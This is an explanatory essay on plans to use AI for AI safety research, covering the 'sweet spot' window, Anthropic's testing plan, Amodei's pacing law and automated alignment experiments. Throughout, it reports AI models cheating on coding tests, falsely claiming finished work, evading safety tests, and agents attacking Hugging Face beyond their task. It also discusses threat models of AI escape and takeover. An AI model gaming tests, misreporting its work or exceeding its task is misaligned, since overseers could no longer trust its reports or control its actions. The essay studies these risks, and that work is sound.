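### The window in which AI is useful and safe

The research route needs a window that Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this window, AI is capable enough to radically improve safety, if people can get it to do the work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better security widens the window, because a model that could take over if it copied itself to outside computers might be safe to use in a data centre it can't escape.

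As in the roadmap for Plan C, a company that can pause only briefly should pause late, but no later than the window, because beyond it AI could take over if it chose to. The company would therefore try to reach the window, stay there as long as possible and do a great deal of safety work.

Clymer would have Magma improve its models at nearly full speed until AI has made software research about three times faster, accepting no safety measure that would slow it by more than about 5%. Clymer reasons that AI below this level poses little risk of an extreme catastrophe, and that rivals wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Moving fast would also give Magma better AI labour, more money and chips, and more influence over governments and other companies. It would use its safety budget mostly to prepare, by warning people about the risks, working out how to get good safety research from AI, and developing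 security that could resist the most capable states.

Carlsmith is less sure about waiting until late to slow down. Developers and governments that slow down early might find it easier to do so again, because they would have practice and the necessary institutions. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger and promises to slow down at the last moment. Clymer's plan has this problem because, from outside, Magma would look much like a company that had no intention of slowing down.

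By OpenAI's measures, its AI is only part of the way to the research ability the plan requires. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. But a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Staff also delegated very little high-level planning to AI.

The window might not exist, if any AI capable of transforming safety research could also take over. It might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it. Or AI might have the necessary skills, but people might have no reliable way to get honest, useful safety work out of it. Carlsmith also worries that AI will automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research, which would give the capabilities loop a head start.

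A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that how much capability is safe depends on who is handling the AI. A company that did everything right could safely use a more capable model than a real company with ordinary coordination failures could. Humanity's survival also depends on every developer staying within its own limit, so one company's success wouldn't be enough.

### Testing the AI researchers

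Before relying on AI for safety research, a company would need to find out whether the AI was trying to help. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to check this without first developing a deep theory of alignment.

1. The company trains a model and examines it at several points, using many methods at once. Researchers look inside the model for signs of hidden aims and try to provoke it into behaving badly.
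2. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training data or in the way training rewarded the model.
3. They return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.
4. Once they no longer find warning signs, the company starts to use the model for research and other work, while continuing to watch it.
5. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the company changes its plans and explains as well as it can why alignment seems so hard.

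Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Its researchers found in tests that unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and they partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

The plan assumes that an AI about as capable as a human expert couldn't hide harmful intentions from half a dozen good, largely independent tests. To do so, it would have to keep them out of its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can interpret, and distinguish real opportunities to act on them from many artificial ones. The author expects the tests to be good enough but doesn't guarantee it.

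Repeatedly rejecting models that fail the tests and training new ones can make the tests less reliable, because this selects for models that pass, and a misaligned model that hides its misalignment well would also pass. The author finds it plausible that researchers with a full set of excellent tests could repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes them all.

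A separate team would therefore try to build a misaligned model that evades all the tests. Success would show that the tests were inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. The author also expects the approach to become unreliable once AI is much better than people at reasoning, especially about safety. By then, the company would hope to have trustworthy AI researchers looking for methods that work on more capable systems.

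### Spending the lead and handing over

Once Magma trusts its AI systems enough to use them, it puts most of them to work on safety. Clymer thinks developers who suddenly gained powerful AI help today would waste much of it, because few people have thought hard about how to judge safety research. Magma therefore prepares reliable records of everything its AI systems do, tools that help people understand AI-written code, and better ways to measure whether a safety method works. It also looks for ways to train AI on expert judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect.

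Managers would also have to assign chips to safety research, because a company that slows its most dangerous model won't automatically do more of it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity dangers. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased computing for other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI concluded that researchers had found other uses for the chips.

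Clymer suggests three courses for Magma once AI has sped up research substantially.

- If the leading developers could plausibly agree to a long pause, Magma should always choose that.
- If they couldn't, and Magma is unlikely to fall far behind, it should go on to automate its research safely.
- If a rival is about to leave it far behind, Magma should stop improving its models and spend everything on safety and advocacy while it still has some influence.

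Clymer calls the last course "self-destruction". By giving up its position, Magma would show that it wasn't asking for a slowdown just to catch up. But one reader of the plan guessed there was only about a 15% chance that the major developers would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down and called for limits, and expected them to ignore a company that was behind. Clymer is only weakly confident in the advice about the second and third courses.

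If Magma continues, it reaches the handoff, for which Clymer sets two conditions. The AI systems must be at least as trustworthy as human developers together with the institutions that hold them to account. The systems must also be at least as capable in every way that matters for safety, including wisdom and the ability to foresee how their work will affect society.

These conditions allow some risk, since human developers make mistakes and sometimes behave badly. But it will be hard to compare an AI research team with a human one. When one employee conceals a problem, a colleague may report it, but thousands of copies of one model might all conceal the same problem. The AI team could therefore be less trustworthy even if each copy seemed as honest as a good employee.

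The handoff may be reversible at first. Clymer's timeline includes a recovery phase, in which human researchers might still discover that they were wrong to trust the AI systems and take back control. This phase comes before Magma has AI that would carry more than a 50% risk of extreme catastrophe if the company simply scaled up as fast as possible, and it ends when the human technical staff have almost no influence left. Once AI is beyond Carlsmith's window, guards and restrictions can no longer make up for a failure of alignment.

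### Protecting people from other developers

A safe handoff at one company would not stop a rival from building a dangerous system a few months later. Magma would therefore share its safety methods with other developers to make it easier for them to be careful. It would also protect its own models from theft and use its findings to argue for regulation.

Magma would also use its AI to help defend everyone else. Karnofsky thought this could work only if the safe AI systems, together with the people and resources behind them, were at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Each improvement in defence would give Magma time to build better systems that were still safe, which it could use to improve the defences further. But Magma would have to keep up with its rivals' AI, which would also be improving.

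The wider version of the research route puts much of the AI labour into such protection.

**Cybersecurity.** AI could make computers much harder to break into, and perhaps prove mathematically that important software is secure. A rogue AI would then have more trouble copying itself out of a data centre or taking over other people's chips. Other AI systems could watch for signs of an escape.

AI could help develop defenses against pathogens, including cheap, rapid diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance, protective equipment and vaccines. Carlsmith also mentions far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms. These measures would help against an engineered disease whether a person or an AI released it.

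AI could help developers and governments forecast how dangerous the next step would be. AI forecasters may be easier to train and check than AI alignment researchers, because people can eventually compare forecasts with what happened.

AI could help rival companies or countries negotiate by looking for agreements they would accept and helping design ways to make their promises credible. It could also help invent technology for monitoring chips. Carlsmith suggests AI may be able to help with coordination before it is capable enough for alignment research.

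Carlsmith also considers using AI to enforce limits on AI development, including by military force, but describes the military use as one of the scariest. Even improving cybersecurity could have a drawback, because strong defences would make it harder for countries to disrupt their rivals' AI projects by cyberattack, which some proposals for deterring a race rely on.

Carlsmith compares his approach to "d/acc", Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal to develop defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin applies the idea to many threats, including pandemics and authoritarian rule, while Carlsmith is mainly concerned with loss of control over AI. Cybersecurity, vaccines and forecasts would help with both men's concerns, and people could benefit from them even if AI never solved alignment.

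### What supporters concede

Clymer calls his proposal "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world", and like Greenblatt he expects a successful agreement to be safer.

The bumpers plan largely gives up on making highly confident arguments that a system is safe. Its author expects that our understanding will probably be closer to that of today's machine learning, where engineers often proceed by trial and error, than to that of aerospace engineering. The author thinks the plan is the best available option if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because an adequate theory of alignment could take many years to develop.

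The plan also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If ordinary training reliably produced aligned AI, a careful company would need little extra time. If alignment required a breakthrough that early AI researchers couldn't make, a lead of several months would run out before anyone solved the problem. Accelerating research would help most between these extremes, where AI researchers could do work in a few months that human researchers could not do in the same time.

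Even then, testing could be slow. A warning sign might force a company to discard much of an expensive training run, or show that safe training needs huge amounts of extra data and compute. Anthropic's plan would then work only if competition and regulation gave developers as much time as they needed. A company without a long enough lead would need governments to slow its rivals, or would have to hand research over to AI systems before it had finished testing them.

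## The case for pacing without a global agreement

An American law could slow all the leading American companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others by being careful. Dario Amodei proposed such a law in the second of two essays he wrote in the autumn of 2026. Under his policy, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training better models but leave enough time for safety work to keep up. He also wants the United States to negotiate with China, but his law would slow American companies whether or not China agreed.

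Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down now.

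### The race to the top

Amodei helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the industry safer by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this a "race to the top" and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI (Amodei, 2026). By contrast, the careful company Karnofsky describes has to keep up partly because somebody less careful may build advanced AI first.

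Anthropic's example spreads mainly through recruitment. When it adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. His more serious objection is that a company at the front also speeds up the field, as Amodei acknowledges, and that other companies then copy the race to superintelligence along with the good practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the stronger example a leading company sets doesn't justify the faster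 race, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

### Why he wants to slow down now

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei didn't sign it. He still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or attack a computer, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the failures and test remedies.

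Two developments convinced Amodei that companies needed that time. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's AI agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

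METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found support for his first concern. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

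Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment. According to NDTV Profit's summary of his plan, they would also fix weaknesses in monitoring and in the sealed environments where they test models, learn more about what happens inside models, and develop tests that powerful models can't evade.

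Amodei still opposes a halt because he values AI's benefits, worries that authoritarian states would build it first, and believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

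The argument about authoritarian states applies only to a halt that leaves them out. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he wouldn't, his case against a halt rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei has that confidence, or of how Anthropic would find out if it were misplaced.

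### From evaluators to China

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. The first is for each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, could speak to employees directly, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

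Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Without them, a company that slowed down would have no good way of knowing whether its competitors had also slowed down. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators access and has begun working with them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

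The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, so governments would have to exempt them. Laws take time to pass, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

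Amodei's last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. NDTV Profit lists four levels of ambition:

- a ban on dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI
- compulsory safety assessments before companies release models
- limits on AI's ability to improve itself
- wider limits on the pace of development.

He thinks the first two are more achievable than a global slowdown. Infobae reports that he compares a limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible. Until there is a deal, he wants the United States to protect its lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump and the Chinese government rejected the September call.

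### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into an outline for American legislation.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
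3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A waiting period would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. **Pacing.** Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

Lifland supports the first three. He expects disputes over which models the government should block, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still rather have the government decide than the companies.

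Mowshowitz also supports the requirements but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Embedded evaluators might catch this if they had enough access to compare the report with what the company was doing.

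### The waiting period

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. People would have time to study each model before it was used to build the next one, and the company could continue research with its older models. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

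Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, though the company may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time. Amodei argues that even this short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

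Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

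Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By his figure, postponing the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the postponement, so the company loses little progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

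A waiting period also sets a company back by less than its full length, because the company can keep doing research with its old model. Suppose a new model would make research 50% faster than the old one does. In 60 days with the old model, the company does the research it could have done in 40 days with the new one, so it falls only 20 days behind. The setback is larger when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which may be why the delays in the table are longer for top-expert-dominating AI.

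The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible results, and Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumed that the 60–90 day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company could use smaller improvements immediately. Amodei's law would probably gain less time than the table shows unless the agency made the wait longer.

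Even on these assumptions, the rule would provide much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Most of that time would have to come from other limits, or the agency would have to extend the wait to many months.

### Compute caps and Plan B

Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. A company could still run as many chips as it liked to serve its customers, but it would have fewer for experiments and training new models.

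Amodei has also suggested limits on compute, but he thinks companies could get around them more easily than around tests of how models behave. He favours checkpoints, at which a company must show that a model has certain safety properties before developing it further. A scheming model might pass the tests, though. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to find out how many chips a company was using for research, which is difficult, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe.

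A simple model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a cap on compute could slow AI progress, measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so a doubling that took four months would take eight. This assumes that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which require compute. If automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more chips, a cap would slow them much less. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the period after AI has automated research, when a slowdown would matter most.

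The AI Futures Project wants the United States to start with a pause. Lifland says the country should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. The project's fallback, Plan B, would apply if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would also try to slow China down, in ways that include the sabotage in the *AI 2040* scenario.

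Under both Plan B and Amodei's policy, the United States slows its own companies and hinders China's without a treaty. Amodei would not pause first, and the measures he names against China are technology controls and better protection against theft, not sabotage.

Either plan has to leave the United States ahead. Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead.

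If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might not be able to continue at full speed, because they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind now but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

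This makes it more plausible that the United States could begin alone, as Amodei proposes. But it doesn't help much if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, because even a 14-month lead spent entirely on safety would fall far short.

### Critics who want a longer delay

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Häggström took it as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50, though he thought the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, Häggström concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

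Häggström supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the company could no longer stop its AI from taking over. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because there may be fewer generations and because it assumes no progress during the waits. The AI Futures Project's median of four weeks, though it measures the delay to a different milestone, also suggests that his estimate is too high.

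How much a few weeks matter depends partly on how soon dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a 14-day rule would do little more than let a company practise slowing down, a benefit Lifland also sees.

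Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the 60–90 day wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Scott Alexander disagrees with people who want companies to stop on their own. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would like a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he thinks survival may depend on having companies and employees at the frontier who take alignment seriously, so he doesn't want them to leave. Mowshowitz replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

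Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier could be worth some added danger from the race if Amodei is right that companies can make the risks "very small". But if the risk stays high even with the best practices he describes, the company is helping to build something dangerous in return for a few weeks of delay.

### Critics who distrust the rules

Some people in the industry think Amodei's law would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said AI companies could police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel.

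To guard against officials misusing their power, Amodei proposes requiring the government to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, so that it couldn't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Le Pogam's worry about officials is still partly justified, because an agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period at its discretion, and nobody can write precise rules for a risk that experts don't yet know how to measure.

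His worry about newcomers applies more to the law's audits and risk assessments, which could be a heavy burden for a small company that reached the frontier, than to the waiting period. The wait would mostly slow the leading companies, because a company catching up wouldn't be training significantly more capable models than theirs. Freedom Bunker also quotes a critic who suspects the opposite motive, that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants its competitors to wait.

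Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's replies to people who think new rules are unnecessary. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and the threat of lawsuits isn't enough either. He would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. States could also pass stricter rules in most areas, which would make it harder for a few companies to control regulation by influencing Congress.

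Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has waited. Anthropic told investors in October that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. It accepts that a delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the delay should end.

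The exemption for safety work is harder to check. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, but it could also make the next model a better researcher. Anthropic decides for itself which projects qualify. Embedded evaluators could review those decisions, but they would need the kind of detailed access to projects that companies have been reluctant to give. The evaluators would also have to decide which models advance the frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

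In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government prepare for pacing but not start it yet. They aren't sure that its benefits outweigh its costs, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. The government would first decide what level of automated research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid slowing companies before there was clear evidence of danger. But the government would need to know how far each company had automated its research, and the threshold would have to be low enough to leave time to act after a company crossed it.

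## Whether AI can do safety research that people can trust

All of these plans except MIRI's rely on AI to do much of the safety research, whether a treaty, a law or one company's lead provides the time for it. The alignment of those AI systems is itself in question. This matters less when people can quickly test the results, as when an engineer runs and times a faster program that an AI system wrote. But nobody can run an equivalent test when the system reports that the next model is safe, because it would mean giving a powerful model a real chance to take over and seeing whether it did.

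### How people judge research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. Some research aims to improve a number. For example, a company can count how often a model tells users what they want to hear, change the training, and count again. Much capabilities research works like this, which is one reason people expect AI to automate it early.

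The research Carlsmith calls normal science takes more judgement. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test their interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics. Scientists have a good record of reaching agreement this way. Much of today's alignment research is normal science, such as the finding that models trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, and researchers can look inside the models.

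Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. In alignment, it includes working out how a future system might go wrong before any system has, and deciding whether test results are enough to call a model safe. Philosophers still disagree about very old questions, so Carlsmith is much less confident that people would recognise good conceptual work from an AI system.

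Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Suppose an AI model has never seen a recent result in string theory. Physicists from another field could try to reproduce the result with the model's help, perhaps by listening to two copies argue opposite sides. If the physicists usually reached the right answer, the debates would have helped them judge work they couldn't judge alone. He admits that such experiments are harder in fields like philosophy, which have fewer agreed answers.

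He is cautiously optimistic that people could build AI researchers as good as the best human ones without major conceptual advances. But somebody would still have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether these AI researchers were safe to use, and that judgement is partly conceptual.

Companies have a commercial reason to solve some of these problems, because they also need to judge AI's work in fields like biology and business strategy. The methods they develop might carry over to alignment. Carlsmith sees limits to this, since a company can rerun a capabilities experiment it misjudged but may not get a second chance after wrongly declaring a model safe. The methods could also arrive late if developers concentrate on automating AI research and turn to other sciences only after AI has become much more dangerous.

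### The objection from circularity

Scher and colleagues at MIRI say that automating alignment research can work only if the first AI systems able to do it are already aligned and trying to help, or are misaligned but people can still get useful work out of them. They find both unlikely on the face of it, and think it would be hard to have justified confidence in either.

The MIRI researchers also warn that the window for this plan may be narrow, because early systems may not be able to solve the problems of superintelligence quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous if they were misaligned. They accept that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version of it and were far more careful than they are now, but they still call it an "irresponsible gamble".

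Carlsmith responds to the first part of the objection by arguing that an AI researcher only has to match the best human experts, and that aligning such a system can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. He compares automating safety research to automating physics, which doesn't require developers to do much physics first. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If the first AI researchers came soon and resembled those models, they might not scheme either, especially if they did short, limited tasks that required no long-term goals.

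OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than a year after he wrote this. The attack makes it harder to assume that a model with a limited task will keep to it, though it doesn't prove that the agents were scheming.

The reply to the second part is that checking work is often easier than producing it. A mathematician can confirm a proof she could never have found, whatever the motives of the person who found it. If people can check safety research that thoroughly, they can use research by an AI system they don't trust. Carlsmith lists this as an option, though he says the idea should scare us and would use it only until people could build AI researchers that weren't scheming.

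Checking may show that a piece of research is sound without showing whether the AI system withheld something better. People also usually judge research partly by who did it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's long, consistent alibi because an ordinary person would struggle to invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

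So the reply works best for mathematics and for experiments that people can repeat. For conceptual research, people would have to rely more on knowing that the AI system was trying to help, and the MIRI researchers doubt that people could know this. The circularity therefore matters more if AI would have to do a lot of conceptual work before people had good reason to trust it.

### Mistakes by honest systems

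Even AI systems that aren't scheming could mislead people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that has confirmed that its first AI researcher isn't scheming. The company uses that model to help study the next one and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts the new model to work on its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

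Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Training rewards an AI model for research that people approve of, so on these tasks it can teach the model to make the mistakes people don't notice. Human researchers also want approval, but the pressure on an AI model is stronger, and its mistakes may be unlike those reviewers are used to finding.

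AI models already misreport their work. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily today, because a program that doesn't work eventually fails. A mistaken argument that a model is safe could go undetected for much longer.

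Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually correct. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper would, even though together they seem to make a strong case. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training.

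Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiments and Einstein's theory eventually corrected them, and the delay hurt nobody. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to discover their mistakes later. But Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how much harder AI mistakes are to find than human ones, and their own argument is the kind of conceptual research that they say people judge badly.

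### Experiments with a score

Developers already use AI to watch for misuse, read other models' reasoning and run audits. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes this as the first of four levels of automation, where people write the procedure and AI does parts of it. Several experiments in 2026 gave AI more freedom. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an AI agent had reduced failures such as political bias with little human help. In April Anthropic reported that agents had outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

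The most detailed results come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and invasion of privacy.

1. AI agents surveyed the existing research on each failure.
2. Five copies of Claude then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a description of it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
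3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for that failure. It rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
4. The researchers tried the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For all ten failures, the agents found a method that improved the model's score on the unseen benchmark. The gains mostly carried over to the conversations and the larger models. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so it was important to choose several good benchmarks.

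Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers they recruited, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

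The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, as researchers normally do. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the comparison used the highest score, which will usually be partly luck because the measurements are slightly noisy. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company could afford to have them try far more ideas than its staff could.

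In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of training examples brought the model to 65% on an automated audit. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Developers would need weaker models to improve stronger ones in this way repeatedly on the way to superintelligence.

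People still had to interpret the scores. In the main experiment, the chosen methods made every model somewhat worse at following instructions. For five of the ten, scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but the check on general abilities could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another Claude model conducted and graded the simulated conversations, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating a run to get a better score by chance, but none of the methods the study reported came from those attempts.

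People chose the failures and the benchmarks. An AI researcher that can lower the rate of a known failure may not help with a failure nobody has thought to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the same paper, limits the claim in its title to "well-characterized" failures.

### Experiments without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI does research when nobody gives it a target. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how language models take on different personas, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Claude had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend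 on running the model and further money for experiments.

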